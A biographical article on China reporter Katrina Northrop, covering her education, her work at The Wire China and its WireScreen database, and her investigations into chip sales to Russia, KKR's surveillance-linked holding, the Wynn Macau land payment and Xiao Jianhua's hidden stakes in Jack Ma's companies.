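# Katrina Northrop: The Career of a China Reporter

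## Education, early articles and the start at The Wire China

Katrina Northrop is an American journalist who reports on Chinese business, technology and politics. She was a staff writer at The Wire China, a weekly digital magazine on China's economic rise, until August 2024, when she left to become a China correspondent at The Washington Post. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal hired her to cover China, as Roush reported in *WSJ hires Northrop to cover China* (2026). Several profile pages are out of date. Documented's *Katrina Northrop, The Wire China* describes her as a journalist in Washington, D.C., and Lawfare's *Katrina Northrop* describes her as a Wire China reporter in New York.

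### Brown, Tsinghua and the first bylines

Northrop took a bachelor's degree in International Development at Brown University, concentrating on China, and then a master's in Global Affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar, according to The Wire China's staff page, *Katrina Northrop*. Brown called her undergraduate subject "development studies". The Schwarzman programme, modelled on the Rhodes Scholarship, pays in full for a one-year master's at Tsinghua. It accepted 147 of more than 2,800 applicants in Northrop's round, according to Brown University's *Brown senior wins Schwarzman Scholarship to study at Tsinghua* (2018), and her course was due to begin in the autumn of 2019.

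Northrop chose to take a degree before a job because she wanted more background first, though many journalists, she remarked in an interview for the Watson Institute's *Student Spotlight* (2019), simply move to China and start reporting. The programme places its students in a workplace for the second half of the year, and she hoped for a newsroom. She had also told Brown that she wanted to work as a journalist based in China, which became much harder within months of the course's start.

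Northrop's first large piece of reporting was a year-long investigation of elder abuse in Rhode Island, which she carried out with three other Brown students under Tracy Breton, a Pulitzer Prize winner who taught at the university. The Providence Journal published it as a nine-part series starting in late August 2018. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Student Journalists, Statewide Impact* (2018), the students searched court files, cold-called police departments, interviewed officials and met every week to compare notes on hundreds of cases. Many cases involved adult children who stole from their parents or assaulted them. Andie Corban, one of the students, had instead expected to find neglect in nursing homes.

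The team also measured the problem, with help from two data specialists because the court data were often partial or unusable. Rhode Island had charged more than 1,061 people with elder abuse since 2000. Fewer than half were convicted, and the average prison sentence was 366 days. Only 13 percent served any time in prison, according to an abstract of the series kept by the investigative reporters' association IRE (2018). Northrop wrote at least one of the stories, and interviewed a former Cranston police officer about the case behind it for a podcast episode, *Former police detective Tori Lynne Heaton talks*. A state Senate committee studying the subject asked to hear from the team, and Breton and one of the students testified that October. "We definitely learned persistence," Northrop told the alumni magazine. The team worked mainly from public records, supported by interviews, which is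 close to what The Wire China would later ask of its writers.

Northrop spent the summer of 2018 as an intern in the Beijing bureau of The New York Times. She told Brown that she contributed reporting to several front-page stories there. One article carried her name, The New York Times' *A Retro Fashion Statement in 1,000-Year-Old Gowns, With Nationalist Fringe* (2018), dated 22 November. The syndicated copy at Pulse Nigeria shows that she shared the byline with Chris Buckley, a correspondent at the paper, although Brown described the article as under her own byline. The gathering that opens the piece took place in November, when Northrop was a senior at Brown, so she presumably contributed reporting from the summer.

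The article is about Hanfu, a movement to revive the clothes that its followers believe China's Han majority wore before the Manchu conquest of 1644. Its promoters claimed up to a million followers, most of them women in their teens and twenties. Buckley and Northrop took both the clothes and the quarrels over them seriously. One financial manager, who wanted a back pocket for his phone and cigarettes, complained that purists thought him a heretic. The article also covered the movement's politics. Xi Jinping's promotion of traditional virtues had given it official cover, and some followers' pride in Han identity turned into condescension towards Uighurs and Tibetans. Kevin Carrico, a scholar who has written a book on the movement, told them that much of the history it cites is invented. Northrop later wrote her undergraduate thesis on the movement, working mainly from its members' online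 forums.

The Wire China's staff page also lists The Atlantic and SupChina among the places that have published her, but gives no titles or dates. SupChina, a news site about China, launched in 2016, later became The China Project, and has since closed. Its farewell notice, *Some sad news*, attributed the closure to legal costs and the loss of investors, after accusations in the United States and China that it was secretly working for the other side.

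### The expulsions of March 2020

If the Tsinghua course kept to its calendar, Northrop was partway through it when the Chinese government expelled most of the American reporters at three newspapers. Steven Lee Myers, who had been The New York Times' Beijing bureau chief for three months, learned of the expulsions by phone shortly after midnight on 18 March 2020, according to ChinaFile's *When China Reporters Can't Report from China* (2020). Buckley was then in Wuhan, covering the coronavirus outbreak for the Times.

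The order applied to US citizens on the staff of The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal whose press credentials ran out before the end of 2020. They had ten days to hand in their press cards. Human Rights Watch noted in *China: Reverse Ban on American Journalists* (2020) that the order barred them from working in Hong Kong as well as on the mainland. At least 13 journalists were affected, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China expels at least 13 US journalists in retaliatory move* (2020).

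Beijing expelled American reporters in response to new U.S. restrictions on Chinese state-controlled media, according to *China to expel American reporters after U.S. curbs its media* (2020), an Associated Press report published by PBS. It had already expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters that year, which observers thought was the largest action against the foreign press since the Mao era. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China to expel 13 U.S. journalists, an unprecedented number, correspondent group says* (2020), a correspondents' group complained of "the use of journalists as diplomatic pawns" by both powers.

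Northrop had interned at one of the three papers and would later work for the other two. More immediately, with so many experienced reporters gone and few ways to replace them, a larger share of American reporting on China had to be done from outside the country, through documents, company records, satellite pictures and people who had left.

### The Wire China and WireScreen

The Wire China published its first issue the following month. David Barboza, its founder, had reported on China for The New York Times for well over a decade, much of that time as Shanghai bureau chief, and won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for work on the hidden wealth of Chinese officials' families. He was working on the idea for the magazine well before the expulsions, during a fellowship at Harvard's Nieman Foundation in the summer of 2016, and left the Times three years later, as he recounts in *A News Startup Focuses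 on Making a Business out of Reporting*. *A Rare Gem*, Scott's 2023 profile of the magazine, reports that Barboza and his co-founder Lynn Zhang, who had worked in private equity, meant from their first discussions to "cover China across borders". That meant following Chinese companies abroad and foreign companies into China. When the profile appeared, the magazine had no reporters inside the country.

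The Wire China publishes 45 issues a year, each with a cover story of about 3,000 words, shorter analysis, an interview and graphics. According to its *About Us* page, editors would like at least 25 interviews for a cover story (Scott puts the minimum at 20) and discourage anonymous sources, and articles include links and footnotes to their source material. This is slow and expensive work for a small newsroom. A subscription costs $25 a month or $249 a year, but this income was never meant to cover the full cost. Barboza first funded the publication with money from angel investors and a large part of his own savings, and the American arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital invested in 2020.

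The other source of income is WireScreen, a database of Chinese company ownership that Barboza and Zhang founded in 2019. Its New York parent, The Wire Digital Inc., also owns the magazine. The idea came out of Barboza's prize-winning investigation. The records that exposed the wealth of the then premier's relatives were public but scattered across thousands of pages of company filings, which nobody had put together. WireScreen collects such papers in the original Chinese (business registrations, shareholder disclosures, procurement notices, patents, court filings) and links the names in them, so a user can trace a company's ownership through each layer of shareholders to a person or an arm of the state. Each link leads back to its source document, according to WireScreen's *About Us*.

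This is valuable to a reporter who cannot visit a company registry in China, and The Wire China's writers have access to it. It also raises a possible conflict of interest, because the parent company earns money from the same policies that the magazine's reporters write about. WireScreen's customers include US federal agencies, defence contractors and companies that have to comply with export controls and sanctions. The Wire Digital's *Conflict of Interest Statement* (2025) describes the two businesses as "separate and independent divisions", but the commercial link remains. The underlying documents are public, which makes the stories easier for outsiders to check.

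### From an interview to a beat

Northrop was writing for the magazine by its first summer. *Jiayang Fan on Writing Modern China* (2020), an early article published on 23 August, is a long interview with a New Yorker staff writer who was born in Chongqing and moved to the United States at eight. Many of Northrop's questions are about craft: how to choose a subject, how to write about a country where most people will never read the article, and what tightening restrictions had changed.

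Fan's answer to the last of these was bleak. At the start of her career, it had seemed fully possible to report cultural and social stories in China. Over the previous three or four years, sources had pulled back even from those, and she now doubted that she could enter the country in the near future. Earlier in the conversation, she had described going to Shanghai to report on agencies that wives hire to get rid of their husbands' mistresses, a trip that led her into divorce law and the economics of marriage. She had suspected some of what she found, but it was worse than she had imagined. Reporting of that kind is hard to do from a desk in New York. Records of company ownership suit stories about money and control, but they can't replace it.

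Much of Northrop's work in the magazine's archive is of that second sort, though it covers a wide range of subjects. *Shots in the Dark*, published on 2 May 2021, examined Beijing's use of Covid-19 vaccines as diplomacy when outsiders knew little about how well they worked. Other articles dealt with John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, the veteran climate envoys whom Washington and Beijing brought out of retirement, and with Chinese state media's enormous following on Facebook, which China blocks. She then wrote about the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which is central to running that region, and about Xu Jiayin, the head of the property developer Evergrande, whose skill with connections no longer protected him, according to the magazine's summary. Later subjects include the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and its founder's moves between jurisdictions, a Hong Kong security firm founded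 by the American mercenary Erik Prince, and investigations of chips and surveillance. By 2024 she was assessing the American law that bans imports made in Xinjiang, two years after it took effect, and tracing the business history of a Chinese billionaire who, according to The Wire China, had pleaded guilty to funnelling illegal donations to New York politicians. *Open Source* is about the method itself, as used by researchers who can no longer gather information inside China and mine the Chinese internet instead.

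### Four terms from trade and company law

Much of this work is about American trade rules. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies companies may sell to which countries or buyers. One tool for enforcing them is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of companies to which nobody may export American goods without a special licence. Being listed can seriously harm a business that has nothing to do with weapons. In *Hemmed In*, Northrop asked whether Washington had gone too far in listing Esquel Group, a textile company whose head, Marjorie Yang, had built its name on social responsibility.

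Controls are hardest to apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include many ordinary chips. A chip that runs a factory machine may also work in a weapon, and the seller often has only the buyer's word for where it will end up. Banning such goods outright would stop much harmless trade, so it is important to know who the buyer is.

A shell company has little or no business of its own, and people often use one to hold assets or to hide who owns them. There are lawful reasons to have one, such as keeping a property or an investment separate from the rest of a business. But a company on the Entity List that wants American chips can also have a newly registered firm with an unfamiliar name place the order, and a supplier who checks that name against the list may find nothing. The connection may appear only in a shareholder register, a shared address or a director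 who sits on both boards.

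## Chips, surveillance and American money: reporting on technology

*The Sanctions Sieve*, published by The Wire China on 2 April 2023, is the clearest example of Northrop's work with company records. It is about American-brand chips that kept reaching Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and about a group of companies that sold them from Shenzhen, the electronics hub in southern China.

The US government had already put two of these companies on its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that keeps the list, added Winninc Electronics in June 2022 for supporting Russia's military or defence industry. It added AOOK Technology eight months later for contributing significantly to that industry, according to its *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). Northrop found four more companies with ties to those two. None of the four was on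 the list, and three appeared to be exporting to Russia.

### How two companies became six

Hong Kong records listed Huang Jun as Winninc's sole shareholder and director, and showed that the company had previously been called Wynn Electronics. The WireScreen database listed a mainland firm still called Wynn Electronics, whose sole shareholder was also named Huang Jun. The name is common in China, so the match proves little by itself, but Winninc's old name makes a coincidence much less likely.

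A third company, Shenzhen Wynn Electronics, had the same address and almost the same name, but a different owner. Yang Kai owned 99 percent of it and all of Kelly Electronic Components, which was in the same building.

AOOK belonged to another person, Yang Fang, but its website had the same ICP number, a permit number issued by the Chinese state, as Shenzhen Wynn's. This suggests a connection more strongly than a shared office building would, because rival traders would be unlikely to share a website permit. Yang Fang's LinkedIn page listed her as manager of Wynn Electronics and also mentioned work at Winninc. In the month after Washington listed Winninc, she set up a sixth company in Hong Kong, WinQ Electronics.

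| Company | Person behind it | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Winninc Electronics | Huang Jun, sole shareholder | June 2022 |
| AOOK Technology | Yang Fang, owner | February 2023 |
| Wynn Electronics | Huang Jun, sole shareholder | April 2023, after the article |
| Shenzhen Wynn Electronics | Yang Kai, 99 percent | Not among the additions of April or October 2023 |
| Kelly Electronic Components | Yang Kai, sole owner | Not among the additions of April or October 2023 |
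| WinQ Electronics | Yang Fang, founder | Not among the additions of April or October 2023 |

All six operated from one high-rise with a budget hotel on the ground floor, and their websites offered similar goods in similar words. A shared address is the weakest of the evidence connecting them. The government's later entries for Wynn Electronics, STK Electronics and Ace Electronics all give the same seventh-floor unit in Hong Kong's Bright Way Tower, yet Northrop's article connects neither STK nor Ace to the network. The three may be partners, or they may simply have used the same registration service. The shareholders and the website permit are stronger evidence that Northrop's six companies are connected.

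The companies repeatedly hung up when the magazine phoned. Yang Fang, whose email address was on Wynn Electronics' website, wrote back that she did not know the companies in question and did not want to be harassed.

### What the customs data could show

Ownership records can show that companies belong to the same network, but not what they sell or to whom, so Northrop used Russian customs data from Import Genius, a trade-data provider. The network exported goods worth at least $2.5 million to Russia in 2022, including parts made by the American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices and the German company Infineon.

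That total covers the whole year, including the months before Winninc's listing, so November and December, the latest months available, are a better test of the sanctions. The network sold nearly half a million dollars' worth of components in those two months, slightly more per month than its average for the year. After Winninc's listing, Wynn Electronics replaced it as the group's largest exporter to Russia. Two months is a short period, but the sales give no sign that listing Winninc had reduced the group's trade. The data end before AOOK's listing, so we can't tell from them whether that listing was more effective.

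The companies had been seeking Russian buyers for years. Wynn Electronics announced on Facebook in November 2016 that Russian staff had joined the company, and it took a booth at a Moscow chip fair the following year.

The Wire China acknowledged that it could not find out what Russian customers did with the components. In those last two months most of Wynn Electronics' shipments went to PERCo, a maker of security equipment in Saint Petersburg that has taken part in exhibitions linked to the Russian military, but the purpose of the parts was unclear and PERCo did not reply. The chips were not particularly advanced. Many would suit a microwave or a laptop charger, although the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had found many of the same ones to be critical to Russian drones and navigation systems. The article counted only direct trade between China and Russia,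 so it left out anything the network sent through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

The network accounted for a tiny part of the whole trade. The Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong’s Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023) estimates that Hong Kong exported around $400 million of semiconductors to Russia in 2022, and mainland China more than $500 million. The six companies matter mainly because they show how easily such a group survives a listing. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a manager at an American chip distributor who described the same practice in Hong Kong, where traders caught in one illegal deal could carry on under another company's name.

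### The replies, and the argument over harsher sanctions

Texas Instruments told the magazine that it had stopped selling to Russia and Belarus at the end of February 2022, and that it did not condone using its products for purposes they were not designed for. This may well be true. Import Genius had no record of direct exports from the United States to the network, so the chips had probably passed through several resellers or come from factories elsewhere. Analog Devices did not respond. The Commerce Department would not say whether it knew of the four unlisted companies, or what intelligence it had used against the other two, and a spokesperson said only that it was "constantly tracking trade flows" through open, commercial and classified sources.

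The experts Northrop interviewed disagreed about how much a manufacturer could do. Kevin Wolf, a former official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, thought the law could not blame a company for what happened "three layers down". Ryan Fayhee, a sanctions lawyer, said that when a product ended up in Russia, he could almost always find a red flag that someone should have followed up. In March 2023 the Commerce and Treasury departments had warned exporters about several such signs, including an address shared by multiple closely held companies. Northrop's checks were in effect the ones Washington wanted sellers to make, but a manufacturer checks its own customers, and the Shenzhen companies were customers of other sellers.

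The experts also disagreed about whether Washington should use a stronger sanction, the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN). A company on that list loses access to the American financial system. The SDN list also reaches further than the Entity List, because it automatically covers any company at least half owned by a listed person or firm. The owners in Northrop's records are individuals, so listing Winninc would probably not have affected its sister companies. Listing Huang Jun, Yang Kai and Yang Fang would have covered at least five of the six Shenzhen companies.

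Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security thought that if the problem persisted, the government had to consider a harsher tool, as it eventually had with Iran. Wolf compared SDN listings to antibiotics, which lose their effect with overuse. If Washington used them too often, Chinese companies might learn to do without the American financial system. Ivan Kanapathy, a former National Security Council official, thought the more basic obstacle was that export controls usually depend on a cooperative government in the importing country, and he accused Beijing of encouraging evasion or at least ignoring it. WireScreen had no record of state ownership in any of the six companies, which appeared to be private businesses seeking a profit.

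Washington did become harsher. In May 2024 it announced nearly 300 sanctions over the war, some on companies in China and Hong Kong, according to JURIST's *US unveils nearly 300 new sanctions targeting China and Hong Kong companies* (2024). That August the U.S. Treasury targeted almost a dozen supply networks at once, naming individuals as well as companies. But unsanctioned traders in Hong Kong and mainland China were still supplying Russia with European components, including Infineon's, according to research by a Hong Kong advocacy group covered in ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

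### What became of the four companies

Wolf had told Northrop that the Entity List changes as new information comes in, "including from reporters". On 12 April 2023, ten days after the article, the government added Wynn Electronics to the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), it did so because Wynn and other companies had tried to evade export controls and had kept buying goods for Russian parties already under US restrictions.

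The same rule added two addresses to AOOK's entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security now listed AOOK in room 2608 of a Shenzhen building called Glittery City, and Wynn Electronics in room 2818, which is official support for the link between the two companies. This doesn't show that the article led to the listing. The rule doesn't mention the article, and a committee of several departments chose the 28 companies and other bodies it covers, in ten countries, so officials had probably been working on it for some time.

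The other three companies are not in that rule, nor are they among the 49 chip suppliers and other firms listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), which took effect that October. Kelly, at least, did not appear to be selling to Russia when Northrop wrote.

### A marketing company and a police laboratory

Northrop's *The Surveillance Stake*, published on 20 February 2022, looked at American money in China. KKR is one of the world's largest private equity firms, which buy companies with money from investors such as pension funds and aim to sell them at a profit. The Wire China counted 16 companies in KKR's Chinese portfolio. One of them, Cue Group in Shanghai, started as a digital marketing business. Three years later, it was promoting face recognition and its connections to the Chinese security services.

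The most detailed freely available account of the affair comes from Courtney Alexander, a researcher for the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), an American union that was campaigning for pension funds to divest from Cue. According to *Testimony of Courtney Alexander* (2022), KKR's Asian Fund III created Cue in late 2017 by combining four advertising, communications and data companies under a Chinese entrepreneur, Shi Kan. KKR held a majority until November 2021, and its executives made up most of the board.

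The product at issue was a pandemic device, the "CUE Real-time AI Facial & Body Temperature Detector". It took the temperature of people walking past, recognised their faces and matched them with identity data. It could also trace a person's movements over the previous 14 days and identify their companions. Cue's website listed train stations, schools, shopping malls and government agencies among its users. The company also advertised functions that had little to do with Covid, such as real-time alerts when a blacklisted person appeared and warnings about large gatherings.

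In an April 2020 press release, Cue had named a government video laboratory in the southern city of Zhuhai as a partner in developing the machine. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was in charge of the laboratory. When Northrop asked, both KKR and Cue denied the collaboration, but the laboratory confirmed in an email to the magazine that it had once worked with Cue and a wholly owned Cue subsidiary.

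The laboratory had no obvious reason to invent a partner, and its answer agrees with what Cue had published before anyone asked, so the denial looks weak on whether the two had worked together. It is less clear what KKR knew. Alexander thought KKR's risk review had either missed Cue's own publicity or found and accepted it, but could not say which. The union also had no information that anyone had used Cue's technology in Xinjiang or to violate human rights. Jeffrey Stoff, a former US official who had worked on protecting technology, argued in the article that this was not much comfort, because a system built for temperature checks "can be easily diverted to reprehensible applications".

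Cue then took down web pages about the laboratory and the device, according to Alexander, who accused the company of a cover-up. The union had copies because its researchers had saved material from Cue's website as early as May 2021, nine months before the article came out. They already knew of the company, but Northrop's article gave them the laboratory's confirmation.

In April 2022 the union wrote to state pension funds, including those of Oregon and Florida, asking them to divest from Cue, and launched a campaign website about the company. UFCW's *Pension Funds Should Divest of Cue Group Owned in KKR Fund* cites the article for the laboratory's confirmation. According to the release, both KKR and Cue removed the web references, whereas the later testimony names only Cue. Some of the funds replied that as limited partners (investors with no say over individual holdings) they could not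 withdraw from an individual investment. One said that it relied on the federal government to flag national security concerns.

Alexander took the case to a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee on 15 November 2022, and submitted Northrop's article with the written testimony. The union wanted a law that would make private equity firms disclose all their holdings in countries of national security concern. It argued that foreign disclosure rules had revealed information that American rules left hidden. Germany had required KKR to name Cue as an indirect subsidiary in a filing there, and Singapore's company registry held the investment figures. KKR's fund had invested $126 million. After selling part of Cue in late 2021, it received a $235 million dividend and valued its remaining stake at $215 million.

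KKR told the union's researchers that it tried to avoid investing in "surveillance capitalism" and that a team under the retired general David Petraeus screened every investment for privacy, surveillance and geopolitical risks.

### DNA machines, Intel and the place of AI

*The DNA Distortion* describes how ANDE, a US biotechnology company, promised "a faster way to a safer world" with its rapid DNA testing machine, then sold it to China's police and public security agencies. The Wire China presented the sales as a question about the role of American technology in China. *The Chip Champion?* covers Intel at a time when Washington wanted to bring advanced chip manufacturing back to the United States. The Wire China considered Intel the only American company with a chance of doing this, but Intel had fallen behind and was trying to reinvent itself.

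Artificial intelligence is important in only one of these four investigations, the one about Cue, whose machine relied on face recognition. Shi Kan told Chinese state media in 2020 that AI had become an important part of the group's business, but this is the company's own publicity and may overstate how capable the machine was. ANDE's product was a DNA test, and the magazine's summary of the Intel article is about factories and supply chains. *The Sanctions Sieve* mentions the most advanced chips only briefly, to explain that Washington already restricted their sale to China and that the Shenzhen traders were selling something much more ordinary.

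## Hidden business partners: Wynn Resorts, Jack Ma and the 2023 award

The Shenzhen chip traders apparently registered their companies in their own names, so Northrop could connect them through public records. Two of her other investigations for The Wire China were about people who had kept their names out of the record by using an alias or having someone else hold their shares.

The earlier one, in December 2022, ran in two parts, *The $50 Million Question* and *The Brothers He*. It was about a payment that Wynn Resorts, the Las Vegas casino company, had made a decade before in connection with land in Macau, the only part of China where casinos are legal. Northrop worked on it alone for about six months, according to Scott.

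### A payment for rights that nobody could find

Steve Wynn, who then ran Wynn Resorts, called it a simple property deal. When he wanted to build a second Macau casino in 2005, the government told him it had already committed the land to a man named Ho Ho, according to his account in The Wire China's *The Brothers He* (2022). Wynn had told The Wall Street Journal in 2012 that Edmund Ho, who headed Macau's government in 2005, first suggested the site. Edmund Ho also introduced him to Ho Ho, according to *Wynn learns risks in Asian market*, a 2014 Las Vegas Review-Journal column.

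A Wynn subsidiary paid $50 million to Tien Chiao Entertainment and Investment, an obscure Macau company. In return, Tien Chiao gave up "certain rights with respect to its business interests" in the project, which became the $4 billion Wynn Palace.

In 2014 an American union, the International Union of Operating Engineers, challenged the deal. It wrote to the Macau authorities that there was no record of how Tien Chiao had acquired any rights to the land, according to GGRAsia's *Macau graft buster gathering info on Wynn Cotai land deal* (2014). Jeffrey Fiedler, the union's representative, described the sellers as a "group from Beijing" and believed some of them were using aliases. The union had a reason to embarrass Wynn, because it was trying to organise workers at Wynn Las Vegas, but Macau's land bureau also had nothing on file that entitled Tien Chiao to the land.

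Macau's anti-corruption commission was still investigating the payment that September. Wynn told reporters that the commission was satisfied with the company's information and that everything about the transaction was "crystal clear", according to GGRAsia's *Macau still probing Wynn Cotai land deal* (2014).

Wynn Resorts dismissed Fiedler that year as a "bitter, unsuccessful union boss" whose accusations lacked credibility. It said it had made a one-time payment for Tien Chiao to give up its rights, and that the government had then granted Wynn Resorts the land for 25 years. This does not explain who was behind Tien Chiao or how they had come to have a claim. The scrutiny eventually died down, and Macau went on to provide 75 percent of Wynn Resorts' revenue, according to The Wire China.

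### The brothers He

Northrop found that the two businessmen on the receiving end of the deal, Ho Ho and Ho Hoi, were brothers from an elite Beijing military family using aliases, as The Wire China announced with the second part of the series. According to a sidebar to the series (The Wire China, 2022), Ho Hoi was He Ganglin, the eldest brother, and the youngest, He Gangqiang, had no part in the land deal, which leaves He Gangyong as Ho Ho. Ho is the usual Cantonese form of the Mandarin surname He, so the aliases hid the brothers' given names more than their family name.

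The youngest brother had a second name, Ho Yeung, which the magazine found in corporate records, land registries and court filings. The sidebar also describes a Hong Kong lawsuit, unrelated to the Macau land, that accused him of embezzling millions of dollars from a joint venture, and a mainland police report about the same affair. The Wire China said that it could not confirm the contents of either, that the case had never led to charges in Hong Kong, and that it had been unable to reach him.

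The series supported two of the union's claims, that the sellers came from Beijing and that they used aliases. Unlike the union, The Wire China had no stake in a labour dispute. The series did not settle whether the payment was improper. Powerful relatives might explain how two little-known men got a claim that the land bureau had no record of. The Wire China wrote that the brothers' background raised more questions about the deal.

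### The SOPA award

In 2023 Northrop won the Award for Young Journalists from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), a Hong Kong-based non-profit, for an entry titled *The $50 Million Question* (SOPA, 2023). The judges called it "a standout and impactful body of investigative work on China's economic influence" and a testament to her talent, determination and ambition. They described her reporting as diligent, organised and often audacious, and said it had led to a variety of stories "shedding new light on the intersection of money and power".

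That is an odd way to describe one two-part series, so the judges had probably read other articles as well. The list names no others, but SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2023) explains that it links to only one story per entry, even when the judges considered a whole package. The other finalists were Hein Thar of Frontier Myanmar and Regine Cabato of The Washington Post. SOPA gives many of its prizes separately to global, regional and Chinese-language publications, but it combined the three groups for this one because it had received no more than five entries.

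### Straw donors in New York

Northrop's most frequent collaborator in the published record before August 2024 was Eliot Chen, another staff writer at The Wire China. In January 2023 they reported together on Wang Qishan, then China's vice president and long a favourite of American business, after the authorities had imprisoned or investigated several people around him. The Wire China's *Loyal Servant* (2023) introduced the article, *The Last of the Reformers?*

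Northrop had a looser link with Documented, a New York newsroom that covers immigrant communities. It republished an article she had written alone, with a graphic by her colleague Ella Apostoaie. The article was titled *Crimes of Passion* in The Wire China and *Billionaire Who Made Straw Donations to Eric Adams Has a Checkered Past* in Documented. THE CITY, another New York newsroom, also ran it on 26 March 2024, with credit to The Wire China (2024).

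The billionaire was Qin Hui, who had just pleaded guilty to making straw donations, in which a donor pays other people to give money to a campaign in their own names. Prosecutors said he had given a total of $11,600 to three candidates this way, without the campaigns' knowledge. Most coverage was about Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, whom The New York Times had identified as a recipient. Northrop instead wrote about Qin's career in China. WireScreen listed him as a shareholder in more than 100 Chinese companies. He had part-owned a notorious Beijing nightclub called Passion, built a film and media business, and received a five-year trading ban from China's securities regulator.

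April Xu and Yoav Gonen wrote Documented's *As a Chinese Billionaire Illegally Donated to Adams*, a separate collaboration with THE CITY about Qin's former wife and her connections to the mayor. Northrop cited its findings in her own article.

Northrop also noticed that when Qin took over an appliance maker in 2015, two of its other main shareholders had links to the financier Xiao Jianhua. She had already spent months on Xiao's files when she wrote this.

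### The Tomorrow Group files

Xiao's conglomerate, Tomorrow Group, had interests in banking, insurance and property. He was known as a banker to China's political elite, and he helped officials' relatives move money abroad and buy and sell assets. In January 2017 men took him from a Hong Kong hotel in a wheelchair, with his head covered, and he ended up in police custody on the mainland. A Chinese court sentenced him to 13 years in prison in August 2022.

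The New York Times obtained the files on a thumb drive in 2018 from a former Tomorrow Group employee who wanted to expose how Xiao secretly controlled companies and how regulators had failed to stop him. The Times had already used them for other reporting. In 2023, Times investigative reporter Michael Forsythe, who had profiled Xiao with Barboza in 2014, brought in The Wire China to help make sense of them, according to The Wire China's *Making Sense of Xiao Jianhua's Empire* (2024). The Wire China said Forsythe worked with Northrop and Chen for more than a year. Muyi Xiao contributed reporting. The two publications released the investigation in July 2024, the month before Northrop joined the Post.

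The reporters reviewed more than 2,000 confidential documents in English and Chinese, including bank and brokerage statements, contracts and spreadsheets, mostly from Tomorrow Group's Hong Kong operations. Two former employees confirmed that the documents were authentic, and the reporters checked the transactions against corporate filings and interviews. The most useful document, which the reporters called a "Rosetta Stone", was a list of the British Virgin Islands shell companies that Xiao used and of their nominal owners, stand-ins known as "white gloves".

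They found from these papers that over five years Xiao's company had secretly acquired shares in several businesses of Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba and then China's most celebrated entrepreneur. The investments linking the two men totaled at least $1 billion.

### How $25 million became $160 million

One of the shell companies, Financial Giant, invested $25 million in Alibaba around September 2011 through Yunfeng Capital, an investment firm Ma had co-founded the year before.

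On paper, Financial Giant belonged to an unknown 24-year-old woman whose family came from a small place near Russia. The Swiss banks UBS and J. Safra Sarasin had opened brokerage accounts for the company. No ordinary search would have connected her to Xiao, but the Tomorrow Group files showed that her family acted as stand-ins for him and that she was holding the Alibaba shares on his behalf.

Alibaba went public in New York on 19 September 2014, and the stake was worth $160 million that day, according to The Wire China. It had grown to 6.4 times its original value in three years, a paper gain of $135 million.

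Later deals were more complicated. Ma's friend Huang Youlong and his wife, the film star Zhao Wei, bought a 9 percent stake in Alibaba Pictures for about $400 million. One of Xiao's companies financed 60 percent of the purchase and lent Huang $125 million towards the couple's share. The couple's disclosures to the Hong Kong stock exchange did not mention this. Huang later sold some of the shares at a profit of $75 million, and Xiao's company received almost the same amount.

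The reporters considered a third deal the clearest evidence that Xiao was a crucial shareholder in one of Ma's companies. In 2015 Ma and a partner took over a Hong Kong brokerage, Reorient, and renamed it Yunfeng Financial. By the end of that year, Xiao controlled about a third of it through five offshore companies, one of which Huang owned. Xiao's stake was larger than Ma's.

### What Ma knew, and what WireScreen found

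The documents do not show that Ma knew about any of these investments. A former senior executive at Tomorrow Group confirmed that the company was behind them but said that, as far as the company knew, Ma was unaware. Through a lawyer for Alibaba, Ma said that he "never had any business relationship with Mr. Xiao". The lawyer added that, as far as Alibaba and its affiliates knew, the alleged connections had no basis in fact.

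Ma's denial is compatible with the findings, since stand-ins were used to keep Xiao's name out of the deals. The lawyer's broader statement is harder to accept, given the contracts, the spreadsheets and the confirmation from inside Tomorrow Group. The two men had probably met. One person close to Xiao said they met at a Beijing club in 2013, and an undated photograph showed them drinking a toast, but neither is evidence of a business relationship.

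The leaked files reached the Times in 2018, so they could not show what Xiao's associates owned after that. WireScreen data helped fill this gap by showing that people in Xiao's network controlled about 0.1 percent of Ant Group, Ma's payments and lending company, as it prepared to go public in 2020. The reporters then used other documents and interviews to confirm that one investor, Liu Di, was a stand-in for Xiao.

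At the expected valuation of more than $313 billion, the network's shares would have been worth about $307 million. The Wire China's background article says the network "stood to make" over $300 million, but that was the value of the shares, not the profit on them. By then Xiao had been in detention for more than three years, so it is less certain that he still controlled his associates' holdings. Chinese regulators halted the offering in November 2020. The reporters could not establish whether Xi Jinping knew of Xiao's connection to Ma's companies, or whether that connection influenced the decision.

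WireScreen publicised its part in the investigation on the day of publication with a press release, *New York Times and Wire China Expose Secret Criminal Investor...* (2024). The release credits the Times with obtaining the documents, but it also advertises WireScreen's database, claiming that it does "in seconds" what used to take Barboza months. In this case, three reporters with a leaked list of names still needed more than a year. The release also describes an "undisclosed alliance" between Ma and Xiao, which goes well beyond the investigation, which found no evidence that Ma knew.

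## China correspondent at The Washington Post, then The Wall Street Journal

The Washington Post named Northrop a China correspondent in July 2024, the week the Jack Ma investigation came out, and she started in August. She was to be based in Taiwan and work closely with Christian Shepherd, a correspondent in Singapore, and the rest of the China team in Taipei and Seoul, according to *Katrina Northrop named The Posts China correspondent* (2024), an anonymous repost of the newspaper's announcement.

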